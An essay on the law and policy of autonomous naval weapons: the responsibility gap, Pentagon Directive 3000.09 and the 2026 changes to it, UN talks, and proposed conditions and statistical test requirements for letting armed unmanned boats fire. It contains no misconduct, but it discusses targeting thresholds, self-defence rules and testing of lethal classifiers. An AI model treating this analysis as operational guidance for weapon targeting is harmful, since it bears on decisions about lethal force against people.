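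Read literally, the legal definition of a warship excludes uncrewed vessels because it requires a crew. Others, including the US Navy's legal handbook, accept a crew that controls the vessel remotely. The purpose of the definition favours this second reading, since states adopted the older rules behind it largely to end private warfare and make someone answerable to a government. A sailor steering the boat from a van meets that purpose. It's less clear that the purpose is met if the boat chooses its own targets and the crew only receives reports.

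Some lawyers avoid the problem by treating the boat as a weapon of the ship or unit that launched it. This works well for a one-way attack vessel, which resembles a slow torpedo, but less well for a vessel that patrols for weeks and returns.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. In outline, it runs:

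1. A navy may use a weapon only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. An autonomous weapon will sometimes make choices that its designers and commander could neither predict nor control.
3. People aren't responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.
4. The weapon isn't responsible either, because it can't understand blame or suffer punishment.

So nobody is responsible for some of the deaths, and navies shouldn't use such weapons.

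The claim about machines seems sound. The argument from unpredictability is weaker, because an officer can know how often a machine makes mistakes without knowing when. If he expects about 48 mistakes in 1,000 shots, as at the 95.2% threshold, it would be odd to excuse him because he didn't know which shots would be mistakes. If nobody has measured the error rate, sending the boat out is reckless, and he can be held responsible for that.

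This leaves failures that careful testing couldn't have revealed. They look more like accidents, as when a shell with a faulty fuse falls short, and navies don't give up guns because such deaths sometimes have no culprit. The first premise is therefore too strong as it stands. But an autonomous weapon could make such deaths more common, and many people may each have contributed a little, including the engineer who chose the training pictures, the official who approved the boat and the officer who drew the patrol area. (At Minab, too, staff assumed that something else was doing the check.)

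Under official American policy, people remain responsible. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war. Convicting someone of a war crime for breaching that duty would be difficult, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. In 1945 a British court sentenced the captain of the German submarine U-852 to death for ordering his crew to fire on the rafts and wreckage of the steamer *Peleus*, where survivors were floating. An officer whose unmanned boat mistakes a trawler for a missile boat has given no such order. The rule that punishes commanders for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes doesn't fit well either, since a boat can't commit a crime. Discipline for negligence is more likely, along with compensation from the state.

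A human crew doesn't guarantee accountability. After the *Vincennes* killed 290 people, the Navy court-martialled nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Delegating decisions to machines may weaken accountability further by giving everyone involved one more thing to blame, although defenders of delegation can say it would leave things no worse.

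### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the current American rules. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon.

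The directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It doesn't require a person in the loop for every shot. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive in 2023 and told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

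Pentagon policy requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before it enters service. They must verify, among other things, that its design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the weapon's software, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", though the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

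Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The directive sets no error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator chooses the target. A weapon ordered to sink a particular flotilla would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review. If it were ordered to sink any Ghadir-class submarine it found, it would be autonomous, because a type of vessel doesn't count as a specific group.

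The exemptions matter a great deal at sea. The directive excludes mines, so it would not apply even to CAPTOR. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need senior review, as long as they select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vessels, and its wording doesn't limit it to such attacks.

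That seems backwards, since firing to defend an unmanned boat is usually harder to justify than firing to defend a frigate. It's also unclear whether a speedboat with two people aboard counts as materiel, a term for which the directive refers readers to a Pentagon dictionary. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, and the operator must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which could become impossible if the link is jammed.

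Unarmed craft are also outside the directive, even though a scout boat's report can lead directly to a strike. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A House proposal would move in that direction by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

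### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as people starting actions, and a new chapter on the future foresees AI starting them under human monitoring. As NDTV reports, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply any. The public can't check the context because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

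On 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced an earlier national security memorandum on AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The update must provide for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

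The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have been made public by early December. On 24 July, Just Security treated the update as still to come, and autumn accounts of Pentagon autonomy policy describe no new text. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice needn't be public. The 2023 version is therefore the best guide to the rules in force.

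Congress may write some of those rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, fail-safe manual control and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and bar autonomous systems and AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

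Records of target selection would help narrow the responsibility gap, because investigators can't blame anyone fairly without knowing what the machine detected and why it fired. The requirement for supervision will be hard to meet underwater, where an operator may be out of contact for most of a mission. The office that would check the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Existing rules are already producing mixed results. In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main findings:

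- Six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations.
- Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment.
- The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the guidelines come from a nonbinding 2021 memo. Finding risks can also be a sign of careful work. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for weapons. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the oversight office's responsibilities and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

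On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander and 1 October 2027 to begin operating. She writes that creating the command requires legislation. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create it himself, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law.

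The approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and Vincent's account of the memo does not cover who would authorise a shot. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. An organisation whose success depends on fielding these systems would then help decide whether they were ready, and independent testers would have less money to check its work.

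### Is a human always in the loop?

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". None of the official texts for which details are available requires this.

| Text | Status | Must a person approve each shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force, as far as is known | No |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Approved but unpublished | Describes this as current practice; expects it to change |
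| Presidential memorandum (June 2026) | In force | Published accounts mention no such rule |
| Senate committee's bill | Draft | No, but a person must be able to stop the attack |
| Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg | Press statement | Yes, for "critical" decisions |

The statement may accurately describe how the Pentagon uses AI now. But Phalanx in automatic mode chooses and shoots at missiles without approval, so the statement can't cover every machine the Navy owns unless the official would not count Phalanx as AI or its shots as critical. A description of current practice also offers no protection if the practice changes, and the Pentagon's own doctrine describes how it might change.

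### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also centred on the difference between practice and rule. The company wanted its contract to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its AI in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. By June, AP reports, Trump had tried to stop federal agencies from using the company's chatbot, Hegseth had sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

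In Anthropic's favour, current policy does not guarantee the reliability the company finds lacking, or require a human to make the final decision, as it wants. A supplier can also reasonably refuse to sell something for a use it thinks dangerous.

The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a contractor's terms of service shouldn't interfere with a commander's lawful orders. If every supplier added its own conditions, nobody could plan an operation around their products. The guarantee would also have created a restriction that US policy deliberately leaves out. If a human is always in the loop, the guarantee would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time, but it would have done so later, when practice is expected to change under the doctrine.

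### Britain and China

British policy, which covers the Royal Navy, is stricter in tone than the American directive. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle, and the government has said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the directive's "appropriate", and involvement over a lifecycle can include design and testing. Like the American rules, British policy allows Phalanx, which the Royal Navy uses, and doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

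In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it was lethal, worked without any human control, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any navy would want a weapon like that. The ban would not cover a patrol boat that picked its own targets if an operator could switch it off.

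### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

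Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules, and about 100 supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

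Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it "watered-down" (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the experts finally have a text to write after more than a decade of discussion, but any one country can still block it in 2028. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the General Assembly, so supporters could negotiate elsewhere. However, a treaty without the main military powers might have little effect on the navies most likely to arm unmanned boats.

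The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Such rules would probably still allow guns that shoot down missiles. For armed patrol boats, negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon that fires at a crewed skiff is targeting the skiff or the people in it.

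## Conditions for delegating an engagement

Neither the law of naval warfare nor American policy outright bans a machine from firing without a person's approval, so the limits a navy sets before sending out an armed boat matter a great deal. Eight conditions recur in proposals by engineers, lawyers and officers: a narrow class of targets, limits on area and time, few civilians nearby, defensive use only, a working means of recall, tested behaviour, a named commander who is responsible, and monitoring and records after release. These conditions are more useful to a designer than "the right degree of autonomy" because an officer can check whether a particular boat meets them.

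### Limits on targets, place and time

A narrow class of targets makes recognition easier and lets a commander foresee what the weapon might hit. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons, suggests a way to judge how narrow a class is. A *target profile* is the pattern of sensor readings that sets a weapon off, such as an object approaching a ship above a certain speed. The weapon will attack anything that fits the pattern, whatever its designers call the class. If the profile for "missile boats" is "a hull about 50 metres long doing more than 25 knots", some ferries and neutral patrol ships also fit it, and the class is wider than its name suggests.

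A target profile that identifies warships perfectly still doesn't show whose they are. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When robots rule the waves*, point out that a machine may need data on a ship's past movements and current behaviour to distinguish an enemy from a neutral. The machine must also detect whether the enemy has surrendered. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might carry a "surrender beacon" that machines could detect, but no such beacon is in general use.

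Limiting where and for how long a machine operates reduces how much it has to work out for itself. *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air Force university paper by Cook, considers the popular demand for "meaningful human control" useless until someone defines the term. It proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for ten minutes needs less discernment than one that roams for a month, because its commander can know most of what it will encounter.

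This knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a commander confirms that a circle of sea 5 kilometres in radius is empty, a ferry doing 25 knots can reach the centre six and a half minutes later.

One condition for delegating an engagement is that few civilians are nearby, which is the usual reason for thinking that delegation should start at sea. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a summary of a long-running research project, telling friend from foe is "much simpler on the ocean than it is on land". That is plausible in the middle of the Pacific but much less so in a strait that 1,000 vessels pass through, and navies often have to fight in straits.

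A navy can announce a danger area to keep civilians out, but this also keeps out the trade the navy may be there to protect. Sparrow and Lucas worry that armed autonomous vessels could have a similar "chilling" effect without any announcement, if shipowners refuse to sail near them even when the risk is tiny. CAPTOR caused no such alarm, but it stayed where the Navy put it, targeted only submarines and never killed a civilian.

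### Machines that target machines

In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, made the best-known proposal for limiting delegation to a narrow class of targets. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* he complained that fear of accidental killing kept an operator "welded" to each armed unmanned system, which made large numbers of them unaffordable. He wanted to "let the machines target other machines" and leave the targeting of people to human operators.

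Canning's machine would look for weapons, warn whoever was holding one, perhaps drive him away from it with a non-lethal device, and then destroy the weapon. Canning wanted the enemy to be able to choose between abandoning his weapon and dying with it. He compared the enemy to an archer and would let the machine attack the bow and arrow but not the archer. If a commander wanted to attack a person, an operator would take over by remote control.

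Canning's precedents included Phalanx, Patriot, the automatic mode of Aegis, CAPTOR, and a Tomahawk missile that searched for ships. He acknowledged that people might still die "as a secondary consequence" of an attack on a weapon. This is a large concession, because a torpedo that sinks a submarine can kill a hundred people. He quoted a military lawyer who said that in many situations it makes no legal difference whether an attacker targets the gun or the person holding it.

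Sparrow and Lucas observe that an attacker can rarely target some of the people on a vessel without endangering them all. For example, an unmanned patrol boat might face a skiff 300 metres away with two men aboard and a machine gun bolted to the bow. If both boats are pitching, shots aimed at the gun will probably hit the gunner. On land he could drop a rifle and walk away, but here he can only jump overboard or move to the stern and hope the machine detects the movement. If he jumps, he is shipwrecked, and the navy has a duty to try to rescue him. If the skiff is full of explosives, the boat itself is the weapon, and destroying it kills everyone aboard.

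Finding a weapon also doesn't establish that its owner is an enemy, because fishermen in pirate waters sometimes carry rifles.

Canning's rule therefore works at sea mainly against targets with nobody aboard, such as missiles, drones, mines and unmanned attack boats. With attack boats, the machine must also detect whether the boat is empty. A machine programmed to be cautious would hold fire on an empty boat carrying dummies. It might also fire on a crewed boat if the two men aboard were lying on the deck.

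Campaigners draw a similar line between people and objects. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that would target people directly. One reason, given in the group's *Targeting people* (2019), is that a machine may attack the wrong people, such as civilians or fighters who are out of action. Targeting the skiff instead of the men does not reduce that danger.

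### Who decides that an attack is immediate?

In October 2026 Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who led the US Navy from 2007 to 2011, argued that people should keep the decision to fire except in immediate self-defence. This rule would stop a machine from starting a fight, and it is consistent with navies' existing acceptance of automatic defensive fire from the Phalanx gun.

But either a person or the machine has to decide that an attack is immediate. If a person does, the exception delegates only the last few seconds, but if the machine does, it is judging intent, which Roughead's rule was meant to leave to people.

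A navy could write down in advance what counts as an immediate attack. Speed and course are nearly enough to define one by a missile. For a boat, the rule might be "closing at more than 30 knots within 500 metres". The officer who chose those numbers would have decided, perhaps months earlier in an office, which speedboats look like attackers. In Reifschneider's port-security tests, two checks of this kind flagged about one in eight real encounters with harmless pleasure boats.

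Sparrow and Lucas consider a stricter rule, under which the machine attacks only vessels that are firing. This would prevent many mistakes, but they note that it would make the machine much less useful for attacking ships or denying an area to an enemy. The machine would also miss a boat full of explosives, which never fires a shot, and it could kill frightened fishermen who fire into the air when an unlit, unmanned boat approaches them at night.

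The self-defence exception must also specify what an unmanned boat may defend. A boat that defends only itself is protecting equipment. If the exception also covers nearby ships, the boat must judge threats to other vessels, often from farther away. A commander can also create the emergency by stationing an armed boat in the path of an unknown vessel, whose ordinary course then looks like an attack.

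### Orders that software can check

In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) tried to make machines obey limits that people can read. Brutzman and Blais worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Wu was an engineer at Raytheon, the weapons manufacturer that funded the work.

Orders for an unmanned system can divide its mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, and each outcome leads to a named next phase. Exceptions include breaking an ethical limit or being about to break one. An example mission to recover a sailor who has fallen overboard has five working phases and three ways to stop, so a person can check all 15 transitions by hand. Software can then translate the orders into logical statements and search them for contradictions, such as an attack that no earlier step authorises.

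The school had learned the value of simple logic from its own vehicles. In the 1990s it gave an underwater vehicle called Phoenix software that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning. The software worked at sea, but the researchers found they couldn't, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of phases and checked every possible outcome.

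One of their lethal scenarios has a gang in small boats chasing a merchant ship, far from the nearest warship. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, set out the steps:

1. The warship launches an unmanned craft, which finds the merchant ship and follows it from beyond the range of small arms.
2. The craft confirms what it has authority to do, then goes closer to photograph every nearby contact.
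3. It labels each contact friend, foe, neutral or unknown, from behaviour or by matching images and signals. A person must confirm the labels before anyone can authorise lethal force.
4. Warnings begin, by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio. The craft also alerts the merchant crew, because warnings may provoke an attack.
5. The craft watches how the pirates respond. If they retreat, it goes back to following the merchant ship. If they don't, the warnings escalate, and the human commander can order a warning shot.
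6. Once a person has authorised lethal force, the craft attacks the boats in order of priority, beginning with the greatest threats to the merchant ship. People watching can interrupt it.

The human checks at steps 3 and 6 are well placed, because a person confirms who the boats are before deciding to attack them. But in step 6 the craft chooses which boat to shoot next and continues for as long as it is authorized. The diagram for this phase includes a check for whether the pirates are retreating, but no branch for surrender, for a fishing boat that enters the area after step 3, or for men in the water.

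A logic checker might miss those gaps, since a mission with no surrender branch can still be logically consistent. The checker can find a missing step only if somebody has written a rule that requires it.

Step 3 also includes the hardest part of the job, identifying contacts, without breaking it down. A Naval Postgraduate School table from the same line of research lists mission tasking as defined and partly tested, but leaves identification to existing command systems. An order never to attack neutral vessels protects a vessel only if it has been correctly identified as neutral.

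Brutzman and colleagues address deception in another scenario, in which an enemy hides transmitters on a hospital ship so that it gives off threatening signals. In one version, the swarm reacts to the signals alone and attacks the ship. In the other, it compares the signals with other information and asks a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, and the swarm searches for the intruders instead. The scenario is a good argument for asking a person, although it takes place in port, where asking is easy.

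According to the report, the method still needed to be demonstrated for all of its missions. The report makes a reasonable case that a remote machine can follow a person's orders, but it does not show that the machine can choose a target on its own.

### Recall, responsibility and records

The Mitchell Institute (2024) lists "governable" and "traceable" among the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. For a weapon, this roughly means people can stop it and can find out afterwards why it acted.

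A commander can recall a weapon when the facts change, but only if the link works and the weapon can still turn away. Sparrow and Lucas therefore want autonomous weapons to make themselves harmless either on instruction or, as the 1907 treaty requires of drifting mines, after a set period.

One compromise is for the machine to refer the decision to a person whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a threshold. This assumes the machine can judge its own uncertainty better than it can identify the target, which may not be true, and an overconfident classifier would seldom refer a decision.

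Naming a responsible commander gives one officer a strong reason to ask difficult questions before launch. Brutzman and colleagues argue that commanders can answer only for orders they understand, so naming an officer achieves little if that officer comes on watch and inherits forty boats with settings a contractor chose. At a minimum, the officer should have seen the error figures and be free to refuse. If another ship takes over a boat mid-mission, the navy should record who is now responsible for it.

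Canning wanted armed machines to record what their sensors detected before and during an engagement, like the cameras in police cars, partly so that a navy could prove an enemy had tricked its machine. Brutzman and colleagues propose a tamper-resistant ledger of orders. If an enemy captured a boat and used it to attack a neutral ship, the ledger would show the boat's owners had never given the order.

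In both examples the records clear the navy. They should be equally able to show that it was at fault, which is a good reason to let someone outside the navy see them. Records can't prevent the first wrongful attack, but investigators may be able to use them to prevent later ones if they also study near misses. If a boat sinks, its records are lost unless it has already transmitted them.

### What a clean test record proves

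Brutzman and colleagues want unmanned systems to earn qualifications for particular missions, much as sailors do. The four levels range from recovering a sailor close to the ship to protecting a force against a deceptive enemy. Even at the top level, a person must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, so no level qualifies a machine to fire on its own decision.

Such a qualification would require a very long test. Suppose a classifier meets *n* innocent vessels, makes no mistakes, and has a true false-alarm rate of *e*. If the encounters are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest *e* that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit, and for small error rates it is close to

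**3/n**

A navy therefore needs about 31,500 encounters without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below the one in 10,500 needed for firing in the strait. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 50,000. A boat that meets 100 vessels a day would need 315 days to reach 31,500 encounters, and ten boats would need about a month. Someone would also have to establish what each vessel actually was.

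The encounters must also be independent. If the boats reached the total by seeing 1,050 local vessels 30 times each, the test might provide little more evidence than 1,050 independent encounters, which would put the limit at about one in 350.

Clearing civilians from the area makes the test much shorter. If an order reduced the innocent traffic from 998 vessels to 18 and the two hostile boats stayed, a false-alarm rate of one in 190 would meet the threshold, and about 570 encounters without a false alarm would demonstrate it. The result would apply only while the area stayed that empty. Showing that the classifier catches at least 95% of hostile boats takes only about 60 encounters without a miss, but the navy would have to stage them with its own sailors playing the enemy.

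Simulation can run 31,500 encounters quickly. It is good for finding faults, especially in rare combinations such as a lost link during a warning, and for checking that a boat stops when its permission runs out. It can't establish the error rate at sea, because every simulated wave and fishing boat comes from a model. Replaying real recordings gives better evidence about recognition but little about how an encounter would unfold, because a recorded skipper can't respond to a new warning.

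After a software update, the evidence from the 31,500 encounters may no longer apply, since they tested the old version. An update that corrects one mistake can introduce others. Engineers can easily replay old recordings through the new version, but if they used those recordings to improve it, the test will overstate its accuracy. Most of the evidence should still hold if the update affects only the engine controls, but if it affects the classifier, the navy has to show again that the error rate is low enough.

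An adapting enemy is a more serious difficulty because the 3/*n* rule assumes that future encounters will resemble the test. Suppose the one mistake in 10,500 occurs when a skiff with a blue tarpaulin crosses low sunlight. This almost never happens in ordinary traffic, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can recreate those conditions every evening. Navies should hire teams to look for such weaknesses first. A six-month search that finds nothing is encouraging, but it can't be converted into an error rate.

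### Three engagements

The table applies the conditions to three possible engagements.

| Condition | Missile approaching an unmanned escort | Fast boat among fishing craft | Submarine contact with no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow class | Yes, by speed and course | No | Yes for type, no for nationality |
| Limited area and time | Yes | Area only | Only if the orders set both |
| Few civilians | Usually | No | Yes, underwater |
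| Defence only | Yes | Unclear until late | Rarely |
| Working recall | Until the gun fires | While the link lasts | No |
| Tested behaviour | Largely possible | Not for intent | Partly possible |
| Named commander | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Records | Possible | Possible | If the vehicle survives |

Suppose an unmanned escort with an automatic gun is sailing two kilometres from a crewed supply ship when a missile comes in low at 300 metres a second. A commander could reasonably delegate this shot, as navies already do with Phalanx, because the gun is protecting the people on the supply ship. The commander should block the gun from firing toward any ship within its range.

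Nobody aboard the escort can see that a friendly helicopter has just taken off, so the order to hold fire has to come by radio. If the radio fails, the gun should engage only objects too fast to be helicopters. This permission should not cover slow attack drones by default. A drone flying at 50 metres a second looks more like a light aircraft, and it takes 100 seconds to cover 5 kilometres, which may be long enough for a person to decide whether to fire.

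A speedboat leaves a group of fishing craft and heads for a tanker at 30 knots. It doesn't fit a narrow class of targets that the machine could use to identify a threat, and there are civilians all around. Nobody has tested how well the machine judges intent, because nobody knows how to. A person may have about five minutes to judge a single boat, and the unmanned vessel can use that time to sound a siren, shine a light and move between the boat and the tanker. Losing the vessel might cost a million dollars, but that is much better than killing a fisherman.

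If an unmanned vessel protecting a tanker loses its link to its operators, it should keep warning and blocking but hold its fire, even though an attacker might get through. If a crewed warship is near the tanker, people there can still decide to shoot. If no crewed warship is nearby, the navy has left the tanker's defence to a machine that can't do the job, even with permission to fire.

An unmanned underwater vehicle that can't contact anyone may detect a sound that its software classifies as a submarine. As with CAPTOR, the contact is very unlikely to be civilian, and Sparrow and Lucas add that the few civilian submarines mostly keep to places such as oil rigs and seabed cables. However, the submarine could belong to a neutral country or to the vehicle's own side. Neutral navies don't publish their submarines' locations, and sinking a neutral submarine could bring another country into the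 war.

An unmanned vehicle tracking a submarine often has time to ask for permission to engage. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers about nine kilometres in an hour, so the vehicle could surface, send a message and try to find it again, though it might lose the contact or reveal itself. Sparrow and Lucas argue that "all feasible precautions" may demand more of a vessel with no crew to lose, including surfacing or using active sonar. They also acknowledge the counterargument that friendly forces may be relying on the vehicle to survive.

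By default, an unmanned vehicle should follow the submarine and report. In a declared war, a commander might defensibly permit it to attack inside a small patrol area that friendly submarines have orders to avoid, if intelligence gives good reason to think that no neutral submarine is there. The permission should expire within hours, because a vehicle that is out of contact for days can't be told of a ceasefire agreed in that time.

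A named commander and good records are necessary, but they are possible in nearly all of these cases and so do little to distinguish a safe delegation from a dangerous one. A navy that presents them as its main safeguards hasn't shown that the machine will fire at the right target.

### The case for moving faster

There is a serious argument for delegating sooner. The 2019 U.S. Naval Institute essay quoted a general on deciding at "the speed of relevance" and argued that if this becomes the speed of electrons, the Navy will depend on autonomy to stay relevant. An enemy that delegates first may fire first. A navy that waits for near-certainty may lose ships and their crews, and nobody will attribute those deaths to excessive caution.

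Advocates add that critics hold machines to a higher standard than the rule of distinction sets for anyone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes this argument and says that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly. The human record is also poor. According to CNA (2018), an American research organisation, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

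The legal point is fair, but a reasonable commander would still want to know the error rate before sending the weapon out. The Afghan figure describes what caused the casualties, not how often soldiers misidentified people, so it can't serve as a benchmark for a machine. In another of CNA's examples, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. A machine that accurately reported "man in ditch" would not have helped, because the mistake was about what the man was doing there.

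Protecting crews is a strong reason to use unmanned boats but a weaker reason to let the boats choose targets, because sailors are just as safe if a person ashore approves each shot. It becomes a strong reason for delegation when the communications link is down or an attack is too fast for a person to respond. Navies have already delegated engagement in the clearest of these cases, defense against incoming missiles.

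How much a navy loses by waiting depends on what it does in the meantime. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US military added autonomy to different parts of an engagement over time, including tracking, ranking targets and timing the shot. A navy could continue this by running the firing software on its surveillance boats with no weapon connected. The software would record each vessel it would have attacked, and people would later identify those vessels and a random sample of the rest. Ten boats could collect 31,500 encounters in about a month while doing work that navies already trust them with. This would measure how the software performs in ordinary traffic, which is now a guess, and a false alarm would kill nobody. It wouldn't test the software against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
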